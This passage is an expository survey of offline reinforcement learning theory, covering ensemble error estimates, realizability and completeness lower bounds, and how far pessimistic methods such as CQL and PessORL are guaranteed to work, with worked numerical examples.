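If the only other assumption is that rewards are bounded, the distance is the L1 error. Yu and colleagues say they analyse the method as if an oracle supplied u.

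The condition covers unseen pairs, so the two-world argument applies to it. Suppose the model predicts that leaving A leads back to A. The L1 error is 0 if that is right and 2 if leaving leads to Z. Without a further assumption, an estimator has to return 2 to be admissible in both cases.

One assumption that gives a bound is that the MDP is linear. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) shows that the width from Jin and colleagues can serve as an admissible estimator in that setting. For general models, *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that no one can calculate the true error, because it depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so one can only try to find an upper bound.

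In practice, Yu and colleagues train an ensemble of networks. Each predicts a next state and a standard deviation for that prediction, and u is the largest of these standard deviations. They write that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees" but is accurate enough to perform well. The user chooses λ, and they advise a larger value if u underestimates the true error and a smaller one if u overestimates it, but the offline data can't show which is the case at an unseen pair.

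Later work often uses the disagreement between the predictions of an ensemble's networks instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the typical choice in methods like MOPO. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) calls such ensemble measures heuristics used in place of an upper bound on the true error.

To see why disagreement isn't a bound, write m₁, m₂ and so on for the networks' predictions of some number, m̄ for their average and m* for the truth. Then

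average of (m_i − m*)² = average of (m_i − m̄)² + (m̄ − m*)²

Disagreement measures only the first term on the right. The second term is the squared error of the average prediction. It can be large even when the networks agree, because networks with the same design and training data can easily make the same mistake. Suppose five networks predict rewards of 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62 for leaving A. Their standard deviation is 0.014, but in the low world, where the reward for leaving is 0, the average is off by 0.60, which is over 40 times as large.

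Disagreement can still be a useful warning. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, trained an ensemble on a problem with two actions, only one of which was in the data. The recorded action gave a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The networks agreed closely on its average reward, and their disagreement about the unrecorded action was about ten times as large. This shows that disagreement can rise where data are missing. It does not show that disagreement is at least as large as the error, because the ensemble would have disagreed by the same amount whether the unrecorded action's reward was always 1 or always 0.

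Ni and colleagues then used the ensemble as an approximate posterior. They deducted no penalty and trained an agent that could try the unrecorded action when deployed and adjust to the rewards it observed. This agent did much better than a heavily penalised one when that action was the better one, and slightly worse otherwise because it spent some time trying the action. Its advantage came from rewards observed after deployment, not from the dataset.

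A learner can test the error estimate u offline by holding back some recorded transitions and comparing u with the model's errors on them, but this tests u only at pairs that the behaviour policy chose. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares several penalties with the true error of learned models, and finds that the error doesn't always grow with distance from the data. A model can be accurate at some unfamiliar pairs, as the jumping robot suggests, and its error can rise sharply at others. This comparison required access to the true dynamics, which an offline learner doesn't have.

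## Is it enough to know the right class of value functions?

The linear MDP assumption restricts both the rewards and the transition probabilities. A weaker assumption, called realizability, restricts only the values. It requires the true value function to belong to some class F that the learner searches, such as all linear functions of the features or all functions that a certain neural network can represent.

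In ordinary prediction, a correct class and representative examples are enough for learning. If the class is finite, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of its size. But in offline reinforcement learning, researchers have constructed problems where learning fails even though the class is correct and sometimes very small.

### Realizability and Bellman completeness

Suppose a learner with the 200 transitions from A and B knows that the best policy's value function is either the one from the low world or the one from the high world. This class is realizable and contains only two functions, but the data don't show which one is right. Realizability therefore has to come with an assumption about what the data cover.

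Many analyses also assume Bellman completeness, which requires the backup of every function in F to belong to F or to a second known class. Here, the backup is the maximising one from Q-learning. The two-function class is not complete. In the low world, the reward at Z is 0, so backing up the high-world function gives actions at Z a value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, but the two functions in the class give them values of 0 and 10.

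Adding functions to a class can't make it less realizable, but a single extra function can break completeness, as Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*. A larger neural network therefore makes realizability more plausible, but not necessarily completeness.

Completeness helps a learner test a candidate function f. The obvious test compares f(s,a) with the recorded reward plus the discounted value that f gives to the next state. When transitions are random, these two quantities differ even if f is right. Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1, with no discounting. The action is worth 0.5, so the two quantities differ by 0.5 on every recorded transition. The average squared gap is 0.25, and all of it comes from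 the randomness of the transitions.

Under completeness, the class contains a function that predicts these targets as well as any function can, and its squared error measures the noise. Subtracting this from the squared error of f leaves the error due to f itself. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) use this test to discard candidates in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q∗-Approximation and Partial Coverage*. With high probability, the true function remains, and all the remaining candidates nearly satisfy the Bellman equation on average along the best policy's path, provided the data cover that path.

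Completeness also has to hold at state-action pairs outside the dataset, where a backup depends on rewards and transitions that the data don't show, so the data can refute completeness but not confirm it.

### Linear values and evenly spread features

In the linear example with two features, the learner could not estimate θ₂ because the second feature was zero in every recorded pair. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, rule out such gaps by assuming that the recorded features spread evenly over all d directions. They also assume that every policy's value function is linear in those features. Even so, they prove that in a problem with H steps, any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with 90% probability.

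With d = 8, the construction has four ordinary states and one "hub" at each step. The process starts at the first hub. From a hub, both actions lead to the next hub. From an ordinary state, action 1 leads to the next hub and action 2 leads to the matching ordinary state at the next step. The data contain every ordinary state with both actions, equally often, but never contain a hub.

Each ordinary state with action 1 has its own feature, and a hub has half of each of these four features. Because values are linear in the features, a hub's value is half the sum of the four ordinary values. If all four equal v, the hub's value is 2v. One step earlier, action 1 leads from each ordinary state to this hub with no reward, so those states have value 2v under action 1 and the hub at that step has value 4v, with the values doubling again at each earlier step.

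The learner doesn't know the average reward in the ordinary states at the last step, where each reward is +1 or −1. In one world the average is 0 and every value is 0, while in the other the average is 1/2^H and the starting hub has value 1. All earlier rewards in the data are 0 in both worlds, so only the last-step rewards can distinguish them. With 10 steps, the learner has to tell an average of 1/1024 from 0, which takes on the order of a million samples. With 20 steps, it takes about a trillion.

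Errors double in the same way. Suppose a learner fits the values by least squares, working backwards from the last step, and its four last-step averages are all 0.01 too high. After 10 steps, its estimate for the starting hub is about 10 too high, although the true value is either 0 or 1.

The problem is hard because the dataset contains no transitions from the hubs. With 10 steps, the starting hub gives a reward of 0.5 in the second world and 0 in the first, so a single recorded transition from it would distinguish the two worlds.

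The true values are linear in this problem, but the class is not complete. In the world where all values are 0, suppose a linear function values the next hub at v. Its backup gives v to each ordinary state with action 1 and to the current hub. A linear function would have to give the current hub 2v, so the backup is linear only if v = 0. A learner with a slightly wrong estimate of v therefore has to fit a linear function to targets that aren't linear.

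### When an oracle chooses the data

The hub problem has few states, so a dataset that sampled every state-action pair evenly would be enough to solve it. Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether a good choice of data always helps. An oracle chooses which pairs the dataset contains, knowing every problem the learner might face but not which one the learner actually faces. The learner then receives the exact reward and transition probabilities at each chosen pair, as if it had unlimited samples there. These exact values would make the hub problem easy, because the learner would know the last-step average exactly.

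Zanette constructs a problem that remains hard. At the start, the learner can take a safe action that gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the process. Its other actions are vectors a in d-dimensional space with no negative coordinates and length at most 1. The problem has a hidden sign and a hidden direction w, a vector with no negative coordinates and length exactly 1. For a given length of a, the inner product a·w is larger when a points closer to the direction of w.

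Action a leads to a second state with probability min(a·w/γ, 1) and otherwise ends the process. The second state offers the same points but no safe action. If the sign is minus, no point gives a reward. If the sign is plus, point a gives a reward of a·w − γ when that is positive, which happens only in a small cap around w.

In the plus world, the value of action a is exactly a·w, so the best action is w, with a value of 1. In the minus world, every point has value 0, and the best action is the safe one. The best policy's values are linear in both worlds. Taking the safe action loses 0.5 in the plus world, and taking a point loses 0.5 in the minus world.

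For any given w, the two worlds have the same transitions, and their rewards differ only inside the cap. If the dataset contains no action from the cap, the two-world argument applies. The oracle chooses actions without access to w, so it would have to put one in every possible cap, and the number required grows exponentially with d. With γ = 0.99 and 11 dimensions, Zanette's bound comes to more than 600,000 distinct actions.

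An online learner with the same exact feedback needs only 12 actions. It first tries a point at distance γ from the origin along each of the 11 axes. At each point, the probability of reaching the second state equals the matching coordinate of w. The learner then takes w as its twelfth action, which gives a reward of 1 − γ = 0.01 in the plus world and 0 in the minus world. An offline learner whose dataset includes the 11 axis points can also calculate w, but it can't take that action to observe the reward.

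Zanette also proves a version in which every policy has a linear value function. It applies when the oracle selects state-action pairs directly instead of selecting policies to run.

### Four functions and a covered best policy

Golowich and Moitra note that the problems in both papers have a large inherent Bellman error, which means the function classes are far from complete. The data in both also lack state-action pairs that matter to the policy in question. This left open whether a learner could succeed with a complete class and data that cover the best policy. Liu and colleagues prove that it can't in general, even if the class contains only four functions.

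Their problem has three steps and no discounting. At the first state, the learner chooses between actions u and v, each of which gives a reward of 0 or 1. One has an average reward of 0.5 and the other 0.5 + Δ, where Δ is at most 0.25. Either action leads to one of many middle states, half in group A and half in group B, but nothing about a state shows its group. The action with the lower average reward leads to a random state in group A, and the other action leads to a random state in group B.

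Each middle state has a single action, which pays nothing. It leads to a final state, s_A from group A and s_B from group B. At the final state, the learner chooses x, y or z, and the process ends. The rewards for x and y depend on which of two worlds is real:

| Final state and action | World X | World Y | In the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| s_A, x | 1 | −2 | never |
| s_A, y | −2 | 1 | never |
| s_A, z | 0 | 0 | yes |
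| s_B, x | 0 | −2 | never |
| s_B, y | −2 | 0 | never |
| s_B, z | 1 | 1 | yes |

The best policy takes the first action with the higher reward, arrives at s_B and takes z, for an average total reward of 1.5 + Δ. The data cover all of these steps, because the behaviour policy chooses u and v equally often and always takes z at the end. No state-action pair is therefore more than twice as common under the best policy as in the data.

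The best available reward is 1 at both final states in both worlds, so every middle state has value 1. One first action has value 1.5 and the other 1.5 + Δ. The class needs only four functions, because there are two possibilities for the first step and two for the last. The class is also complete, because the backup of any of the four is the true value function.

At the final state, the learner should take z, because the data give no information about x and y, and one of them gives a reward of −2. If both worlds are equally likely, x and y each have an average reward of −0.5 at s_A, where z gives 0. At s_B, x and y each average −1, while z gives 1.

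A learner that always ends with z needs to reach s_B, so it must learn whether u or v leads there. The data contain two clues. One is that the action leading to group B yields slightly more reward, but detecting a difference of Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples, or about 10,000 if Δ is 0.01. If Δ is 0, the rewards provide no clue.

The other clue is a middle state that appears in two transitions, once as the outcome of u or v and once as the start of a transition to a final state. The transitions are sampled independently, so such matches occur only by chance. With a million middle states, 100 transitions of each kind have about a 1% chance of containing a match. A match becomes likely only at around 1,000 of each kind, the square root of the number of middle states.

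Without either clue, the learner has to guess. If it guesses wrong, it arrives at s_A, takes z and collects 0.5 in total instead of 1.5 + Δ, so guessing loses about 0.5 on average. Liu and colleagues contrast this with simpler problems, where a learner that confuses two actions whose values differ by Δ loses only Δ.

This result is surprising because the learner knows most of the values very accurately. It knows that both first actions are worth between 1.5 and 1.5 + Δ, and that s_A is worth 1. But it can reliably obtain that value at s_A only if it knows whether to take x or y there. The maximising backup hides this problem because it uses the highest value at s_A without identifying the action that achieves it.

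The class narrows the value of taking x at s_A to two numbers, 1 and −2, but by the two-world argument, every estimate of it still has a worst-case error of at least 1.5. A single recorded x at s_A would show which world the learner is in. The learner could then collect 1 at either final state, and would lose only Δ by choosing the wrong first action.

In the full theorem, a learner that wants an average loss of at most ε needs at least on the order of

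(1/ε) × min( √S, 1/Δ² ) samples

where S is the number of states. The factor 1/ε comes from adding a new start that leads to the problem above with probability 4ε and otherwise to states without rewards. Only a small share of the data then helps the learner choose between u and v. Since S can be arbitrarily large and Δ arbitrarily small, no sample size is enough for every problem of this kind.

Complete recorded runs would make the three-step problem easy, because each run shows both the first action and the final state. Liu and colleagues therefore extend the proof to longer problems with more layers of middle states. In most of these layers, the behaviour policy has a 50% chance of taking a harmful action, one that lowers the total reward by 2 and leads to a random state from either group. After one such action, the final state gives no information about the first action. In a 24-step problem,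 only about one in a million runs that enter the hard part avoids the harmful action throughout.

### Data that cover every reachable pair

In the problems so far, the data systematically exclude some pairs that a policy could reach. Foster and colleagues rule this out by assuming that, at any step, no policy is more than 16 times as likely to visit a pair as the data distribution is to produce it. This caps the concentrability coefficient for every policy. They also assume that the value functions of all policies belong to a class of just two functions. Even so, any algorithm with fewer than about S^(1/3) samples, where S is again the number of states, loses a constant fraction of the largest possible return in some of their problems. For a billion states, that threshold is 1,000 samples times a constant.

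Foster and colleagues attribute the failure to what they call over-coverage. The data include states that no policy can reach, and these create misleading correlations with the reachable ones. When there are many states, the learner can't learn the transitions. An online learner would avoid this problem because it would never encounter the unreachable states.

Foster and colleagues prove in a second theorem that the problem remains even when the data comes from actual policies, which can't visit unreachable states. Some states in the data are then very unlikely at certain steps, which causes a weaker form of the same confusion. The number of samples needed is again about S^(1/3), apart from logarithmic factors, unless a quantity exponential in the concentrability limit or in the horizon 1/(1−γ) is smaller.

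Concentrability describes the distribution that produces the data. A sample much smaller than the number of states still misses most state-action pairs by chance, and these theorems show that a realizable class doesn't always make up for the missing pairs. With unlimited samples, a learner could find the best policy in these problems and in the three-step problem with groups A and B, but not in Zanette's problem unless the data included new actions.

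### Which form of completeness is enough?

Foster and colleagues' learner has data with good coverage but lacks completeness. Liu and colleagues assume completeness, but their learner's data cover only the best policy. Foster and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Chen and Jiang for a learner with both full coverage and completeness. The number of samples that learner needs grows with the logarithm of the class size and polynomially with the horizon, the concentrability limit and 1/ε, and it doesn't depend on the number of states.

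Other positive results require less coverage, but they use "completeness" in different senses. Greedy completeness, the form described above, uses the maximising (greedy) backup. Policy completeness uses backups that follow a given policy's next action, either for one target policy or for every policy in some set. The table shows how the results depend on these conditions when the class is realizable.

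| Completeness | What the data cover | Class | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | all feature directions | linear | can fail |
| None | every reachable pair | general | can fail |
| Policy, for the target policy | all feature directions | linear | can estimate that policy's value |
| Greedy | every reachable pair | general | can learn a good policy |
| Greedy | the best policy | general | can fail |
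| Greedy | a comparison policy | linear | can match that policy |
| Policy, for a set of policies | a comparison policy | general | can match that policy |

The third row gives a positive result, in contrast to the hub problem. Wang and colleagues report that if the class contains the target policy's backup of every suitable linear function, the number of samples needed is polynomial in the number of steps and features. They also give a second positive result, which does not need this completeness condition but requires the data to be close to what the target policy would produce.

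The last row rests on 2021 work by Xie and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues list among the known positive results. The four-function class doesn't satisfy the assumption made in that work. For the policy that always ends with z, the backup gives middle states the value 0 in group A and 1 in group B, but all four functions give every middle state the value 1. To be complete for this policy whichever split is real, the class would need a function for every possible split into two groups. With a million middle states, the logarithm of the number of splits is about 693,000. Sample size depends on this logarithm, so the class would no longer be small for that purpose.

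Liu and colleagues also keep greedy completeness and add other conditions. If the best action at every state beats the others by a fixed margin, they can bound the learner's loss. The bound shrinks with more data and grows as the margin narrows. They get another guarantee by using an objective that penalises a policy for departing from a reference policy. The loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but it is measured by the penalised objective.

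Golowich and Moitra prove the result for linear classes with greedy completeness. Their proof helps explain why linear classes avoid the failure of the four-function class. They show that greedy completeness gives a linear class a form of policy completeness. If the greedy backup of every linear function is linear, then the backup of every linear function under any linear policy is also linear. A linear policy chooses the action with the highest score under some fixed set of weights.

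This link breaks if the inherent Bellman error ε is small but positive, because a slight change in the features can switch a linear policy to a very different action. Golowich and Moitra restore an approximate version by adding random noise to the weights before the policy chooses, with a standard deviation of about √ε. The policy's action probabilities then change gradually as the features change. Their algorithm's average loss relative to a comparison policy is at most

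coverage factor × polynomial in d and H × ( √ε + 1/√n )

The coverage factor is smaller when the recorded features extend further in the direction of the comparison policy's average features. More data reduce only the second term in the bracket. The √ε term is unavoidable in the worst case, but the problem that proves this uses a comparison policy that is not the best one. Golowich and Moitra leave open whether, when the data cover the best policy, the loss could be proportional to ε, which would be much smaller.

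## What can be guaranteed about a policy when unseen values are unknown?

The results so far concern errors in estimated values. To choose a policy, a learner needs only a lower bound on each policy's true value. For actions missing from the dataset, the prior range provides this bound.

In the three-state example, leaving A can't be worth less than 0, because no reward is negative. Staying is worth 5, if we ignore sampling error for now. A learner that compares these two numbers will choose to stay. Researchers call this rule pessimism. The table compares it with two other rules for a learner at A. "Loss" is the gap between a rule's return and the best return available in that world.

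| Rule | Return in the low world | Return in the high world | Loss in the low world | Loss in the high world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score leaving at 0, so stay | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Score leaving at 10, so leave | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Flip a coin once, then always stay or leave | 2.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Staying is worth 5 in both worlds, while leaving is worth 0 in one and 10 in the other. Pessimism gives the highest guaranteed return, 5, but the coin flip gives the smallest worst-case loss, 2.5. No policy can have a smaller one, because any policy's returns in the two worlds add up to 10, while the best possible returns add up to 15. The two losses therefore always add up to 5, so at least one must be 2.5 or more.

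### Why a lower limit is enough

Write J(π) for the true value of a policy from the starting state, and suppose the learner has a lower limit L(π) ≤ J(π) for every policy. It picks the policy π̂ with the highest lower limit. For any other policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π)

The first step holds because L is a valid lower limit, and the second because π̂ has the highest one. Subtracting both ends from J(π) gives

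J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π) − L(π)

So the learner's loss relative to π is at most the amount by which L underestimates π. This bound does not depend on the errors for any other policies, including those that use unseen actions.

To compute such limits, a learner can deduct a penalty u(s,a) in every backup, where u is at least as large as the error of that backup. The unrolled error sum then shows that L underestimates a policy by at most twice the discounted penalties along its path:

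J(π) − L(π) ≤ 2 E[ u(s₀,a₀) + γu(s₁,a₁) + γ²u(s₂,a₂) + … ]

The factor of 2 appears because an estimate may already be too low by u before the learner subtracts another u. At recorded pairs, u can come from the count-based bound or from the linear width that Jin and colleagues use. At an unseen pair, the learner can skip the backup and use the lowest value in the prior range.

Sampling error brings the lower limit for staying well below 5. Suppose 100 recorded stays have an average reward of 0.5 and all lead back to A. The earlier bounds put the true mean reward at 0.364 or more and the probability of returning to A at 0.845 or more, and both bounds hold at least 90% of the time. If we value every other outcome at 0, staying is worth at least 0.364/(1 − 0.9 × 0.845), or about 1.5. With 10,000 stays, the limit rises to about 4.3. Both limits are above 0, so the learner stays.

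### Coverage of a single policy

The guarantee is useful only if the data contain a good policy to compare with. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure this with a coefficient for one policy, usually the best one. Let d^π(s,a) be the share of its discounted time that policy π spends at a pair, and let μ(s,a) be that pair's share of the data distribution. The coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

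C(π) = max d^π(s,a) / μ(s,a), over all pairs

The coefficient for the best policy, written C*, is a ratio that equals 1 if the data come from that policy and grows as the data contain more of other behaviour. Many older analyses require a limit on this ratio for every policy at once, which is a much stronger condition on the data.

A short calculation shows how C affects the loss. A dataset of N transitions contains a pair about Nμ(s,a) times, which is at least N d^π(s,a)/C. If the penalty at a pair is K/√n for a count of n, the average penalty along the path of π is at most

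Σ d^π(s,a) × K / √( N d^π(s,a)/C ) = K √(C/N) × Σ √(d^π(s,a))

A policy that always takes the same action in a given state visits at most one pair per state, and the shares add up to 1, so the last sum is at most √S for S states. Multiplying by 2/(1−γ) for the discounted path gives

loss relative to π ≤ (2K/(1−γ)) × √(SC/N)

If C doubles, the learner needs twice as many transitions for the same guarantee. Rashidinejad and colleagues' bound for MDPs depends on S, C and N in the same way when C* is not close to 1. It also has a factor of 1/(1−γ)⁵ under the square root, which is 100,000 at γ = 0.9. When C* is very close to 1, the loss shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/N.

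In the three-state example, half the data are (B, go) and half are (A, stay). Starting from B, the policy that always stays spends 10% of its discounted time at (B, go) and 90% at (A, stay), so its coefficient is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Any policy that sometimes leaves has an infinite coefficient, because (A, leave) never appears in the data.

C* is thus 1.8 in the low world, where staying is best, and infinite in the high world, where leaving is best. The 200 transitions are the same in both worlds, so the value of C* can't be determined from them. The only guarantee is that the learner will do nearly as well as the policy that always stays, which is weaker than a guarantee that it will do nearly as well as possible.

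The coefficient C(π) can also be infinite when the possible loss is small. For example, it is infinite for a policy that leaves on 0.1% of its visits to A, but that policy is worth between 4.95 and 5.05. If the recorded pairs are known exactly, the direct bound J(π) − L(π) limits the loss relative to this policy to 0.10.

Pessimism isn't always the best use of a dataset, even when C* is small. In a problem with one state and one decision, Rashidinejad and colleagues show that if C* is below 2, the best action makes up more than half the data, so a learner can choose the most common action. If the best action makes up 80% of the data, the chance of a mistake after 100 samples is below one in a billion by their formula. The pessimistic rule's error bound shrinks only like √(C*/N), and they prove that the rule can't achieve the best rate for every C* unless the range of C* is known in advance.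 But choosing the most common action ignores the rewards, so it works only if whoever collected the data usually chose well.

### Overestimates and underestimates

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, derive a bound that also applies to learners without valid lower limits. Let Ĵ(π) be any estimate of a policy's value, let π̂ be the policy with the highest estimate and let π* be the truly best policy. Then

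J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ min over π of { [J(π*) − J(π)] + [J(π) − Ĵ(π)] } + max over π of { Ĵ(π) − J(π) }

To prove it, take any policy π. Its estimate is no higher than that of π̂, so

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π*) − Ĵ(π)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The first bracket is the loss from choosing π plus the amount by which the learner underestimates π, and we can pick the π that minimizes this sum. The second bracket is the amount by which the learner overestimates the chosen policy, which is at most its largest overestimate of any policy.

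Underestimating most policies therefore does no harm if the estimate is about right for one good policy, but overestimating a single bad policy can be enough to make the learner choose it. If every estimate is a valid lower bound, the last term is zero or less, and dropping it gives the guarantee above.

Buckman and colleagues give an example with 1,000 actions whose rewards are always 0 or 1. The first action has a mean reward of 0.99 and appears in the dataset 10,000 times. The other 999 have a mean of 0.01 and appear once each. The chance that at least one of those 999 samples has a reward of 1 is about 99.996%, so a learner that picks the highest average almost always picks an action whose mean reward is 0.98 lower than the first action's. If the learner subtracts a count-based deduction from each average, an action with a single sample of 1 has a lower limit below 0, while the first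 action's lower limit is still about 0.97.

Large problems resemble this example, in their view, because there are many more policies than transitions and most policies are bad.

For a learner that multiplies its penalty by α, between 0 and 1, they prove a bound in which the worst uncertainty of any policy has a weight of 1 − α. That term disappears at α = 1, but the uncertainty of the comparison policy has a weight of 1 + α. They cap the penalty for a single backup at the width of the prior range, 1/(1−γ). When that width is 10, deducting it from any estimate between 0 and 10 leaves at most 0, so the learner's initial guess for leaving A doesn't matter.

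The deduction has to vary between policies. Subtracting 10 from every policy's estimate would also give valid lower limits, but it wouldn't change which policy ranks highest. Many algorithms penalise a policy for departing from the recorded behaviour. Buckman and colleagues show that this amounts to assuming the widest possible uncertainty at every state-action pair, however often the data contain it. These algorithms may stay close to a poor behaviour policy even with unlimited data. Buckman and colleagues still considered this approach the only theoretically justified option for neural networks in 2020, because nobody knew how to compute valid error bounds for networks.

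### Building pessimism into a model

A learner can also build the lower limit into a model of the process and then plan as usual. MOReL (Kidambi et al., 2020) does this with a pessimistic MDP, in which unfamiliar state-action pairs give very low rewards.

For the three-state example, we can build a pessimistic model by keeping the estimated rewards and transitions for (B, go) and (A, stay) and sending every other pair to an artificial state where the reward is always 0. Leaving A then has value 0, and the best policy in the model stays in A. This is Fujimoto and colleagues' substitute MDP for Q-learning, except that it uses the lowest possible value instead of the table's arbitrary initial values.

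If the estimates at recorded pairs are exact, a policy's value in this model is never higher than its true value, because the policy gets the true rewards until it reaches an unseen pair and the lowest possible rewards afterwards. If the estimates have sampling error, the model also needs deductions at recorded pairs.

A learner can easily identify unseen state-action pairs in a table, but in a continuous space it has to decide which pairs are familiar enough. Buckman and colleagues note that MOReL and MOPO both use ensembles for this and call the technique "not theoretically well-motivated". If the networks happened to agree on an unseen pair, the learner would treat it as familiar, and its value in the model could be too high.

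### What CQL's theorem covers

CQL takes another route and lowers the value estimates during training. In its simplest form, the algorithm minimises the sum of two terms. One is half the average squared gap between the value of each recorded pair and its backup. The other is α times the average value of actions drawn from a chosen distribution μ(a|s) at recorded states. (This μ is a rule for choosing actions, unlike the data share in the coverage coefficient.) Kumar and colleagues set the derivative to zero and find that each update in a table becomes

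new Q(s,a) = estimated backup − α μ(a|s) / π̂_β(a|s)

Here π̂_β(a|s) is the fraction of recorded choices at s that were a, so rare actions get much larger deductions. If the data contain 99 choices to stay and one to leave, and μ picks each action half the time, the deduction is about 0.5α for staying and 50α for leaving.

Their Theorem 3.1 adds up these deductions, and the sampling error, along the target policy's path:

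Q̂^π ≤ Q^π − α (I − γP^π)^(-1) [ μ/π̂_β ] + (I − γP^π)^(-1) [ sampling error bound ]

If α is large enough for the deductions to outweigh the sampling error, the learned value is a lower bound on the true one. Kumar and colleagues assume that every action occurs at every recorded state because of the division by π̂_β. They also require μ to assign zero probability to any action whose share in the data is zero. The theorem therefore covers actions that are rare in the data but not actions that are missing from it.

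With no recorded departures from A, the squared gap doesn't involve the entry for (A, leave), so only the other training term can affect it. If μ gives leaving a positive probability, lowering the entry's value always reduces that term, so the term has no minimum and the value keeps falling as long as training continues. If μ gives leaving zero probability, neither term involves the entry, and it keeps its initial value.

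Kumar and colleagues mention clamping the values to the interval from −2R_max/(1−γ) to 2R_max/(1−γ). In the example, the falling value would then stop at −20. This is a valid lower limit on the value of leaving, but it comes from the known limit on rewards. The learner would get the same number in the low and high worlds.

The version of CQL that most people use also raises the values of recorded actions. Theorem 3.2 covers this version, and the lower limit then applies only to a policy's average value at a recorded state. A single action's value can be too high. At each state, the deduction is α times

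Σ π(a|s) × ( π(a|s)/π̂_β(a|s) − 1 ), summed over actions

If leaving makes up 1% of the recorded choices at A, this sum is 0.82 for a policy that leaves 10% of the time and 99 for one that always leaves. The sum is zero for a policy that exactly matches the recorded shares, so nothing offsets the sampling error in that policy's value.

### What PessORL's theorem covers

CQL's penalty applies only to actions at recorded states, not to unrecorded states such as Z. PessORL, which Li and colleagues built on CQL, adds a penalty for unrecorded states. It lowers the average value under a distribution d^φ(s) that favours unfamiliar states, and raises the average under the data's state distribution d^β(s). A factor ε sets the strength of this penalty.

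Under their Theorem 4.1, the learned value is a lower bound on the true value at every state if ε is small enough relative to α. But the theorem assumes that the learner knows the rewards and transitions exactly, and such a learner could compute the true values without the dataset and would not need a lower bound.

The proof also divides by the data's state density. In a table, the new penalty changes each update of a state's value by

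−ε × ( d^φ(s) − d^β(s) ) / d^β(s) × Σ π(a|s)² / π_β(a|s)

At Z, d^β is zero and the expression is undefined. As with CQL's missing actions, there is no squared gap to counter the penalty, so the penalty can lower the value of Z without limit. "Every state" in the theorem must therefore mean every state with nonzero probability under the data distribution.

Corollary A.1 drops the assumption of exact knowledge and claims the lower bound only for states and actions in the dataset. However, the target policy may go from a recorded state to an unrecorded one, and the proof doesn't control the error that propagates back. The proof multiplies the deductions minus the sampling error by (I − γP^π)^(-1), which adds up contributions from every state the policy reaches, but the corollary's conditions on α and ε make these contributions positive only at recorded states.

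For example, suppose all the data start at A and contain 100 stays and 100 departures. Every departure gives a reward of 0 and leads to Z, where the run stops, so no action is recorded at Z. The target policy always leaves, and its true value at A is 0 in the low world.

The earlier constants limit the sampling error of one backup to 5.7. For this policy, the sum in CQL's deduction is 1/0.5 − 1 = 1, so the corollary is satisfied with α = 5.7. Now suppose that d^φ gives no weight to Z, because the method for detecting unfamiliar states missed it, and that ε is tiny. If the table started with tens, Z keeps the value 10, and the learned value at A is about

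0 + 0.9 × 10 − 5.7 = 3.3

This learned value is above the true value of 0, even though the conditions on α and ε hold. The overestimate grows with more data. With 10,000 stays and 10,000 departures, α can be as low as 0.57, and the learned value rises to about 8.4.

When d^φ gives weight to Z, the penalty lowers Z's value and this failure may not occur. PessORL finds unfamiliar states by training five transition models and measuring how much their predictions differ. Li and colleagues write that this method "cannot be guaranteed to be precise on high-dimensional spaces".

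### Ranking unseen states low

Under Li and colleagues' Theorem 4.2, if ε is large enough, the average learned value is lower under d^φ than under the data distribution. An individual unfamiliar state can still have a high value, since the theorem compares only averages.

The penalty depends on how unfamiliar a state looks and how high its current estimate is, and the learner cannot determine the state's true value from these. Z would get the same penalty in the low world, where it is worth 0, and in the high world, where it is worth 10. Li and colleagues similarly describe the aim as suppressing values at unfamiliar states so that the agent is drawn back towards the data.

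Such a ranking can be useful without being an estimate. In one test of PessORL, an agent had to find its way through a maze to a fixed goal. The dataset contained about 1,000 expert runs from a single starting point, but the test runs started at random points. PessORL did better than CQL and the other methods tested. Returning to states in the dataset was a good strategy here because those states lay on a near-optimal path to the goal.

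The penalty can also be too strong. On data from an expert controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, PessORL scored 71 and CQL 80, while copying the recorded actions scored 94. Li and colleagues blame the lower scores on overly conservative value estimates.

### When optimism does as well

In the table at the start of this section, staying and leaving had the same worst-case loss. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, prove a general result of this kind for problems with one state and k actions. Their learner picks the action with the highest value of

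average recorded reward + α/√n

where n is the action's count. A negative α is pessimistic, a positive α is optimistic, and α = 0 simply picks the highest average. For every α within the usual confidence range, they prove that the worst-case loss is at most a constant times √(log(k/δ)/n_min), where n_min is the smallest count of any action and δ is set by k and n_min. No algorithm can beat this by more than a logarithmic factor, so all three rules are close to optimal by this measure.

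The result assumes that the dataset contains every action at least once and that mean rewards lie between 0 and 1. It gives little information about rarely sampled actions. With two actions, the bound drops below 1, the largest possible loss, only when both actions have at least about 208 samples. If an action has no samples, the formula divides by zero, and the two-world argument applies instead.

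The rules tie because each has its worst case on a different problem. According to Xiao and colleagues' bounds, pessimism does well if at least one good action has many samples. Optimism does well if every action worse than some good action has many samples, because the learner can then rule out the worse ones. If only bad actions have many samples, the pessimistic learner picks one of them, while the optimistic learner tries something else and does better.

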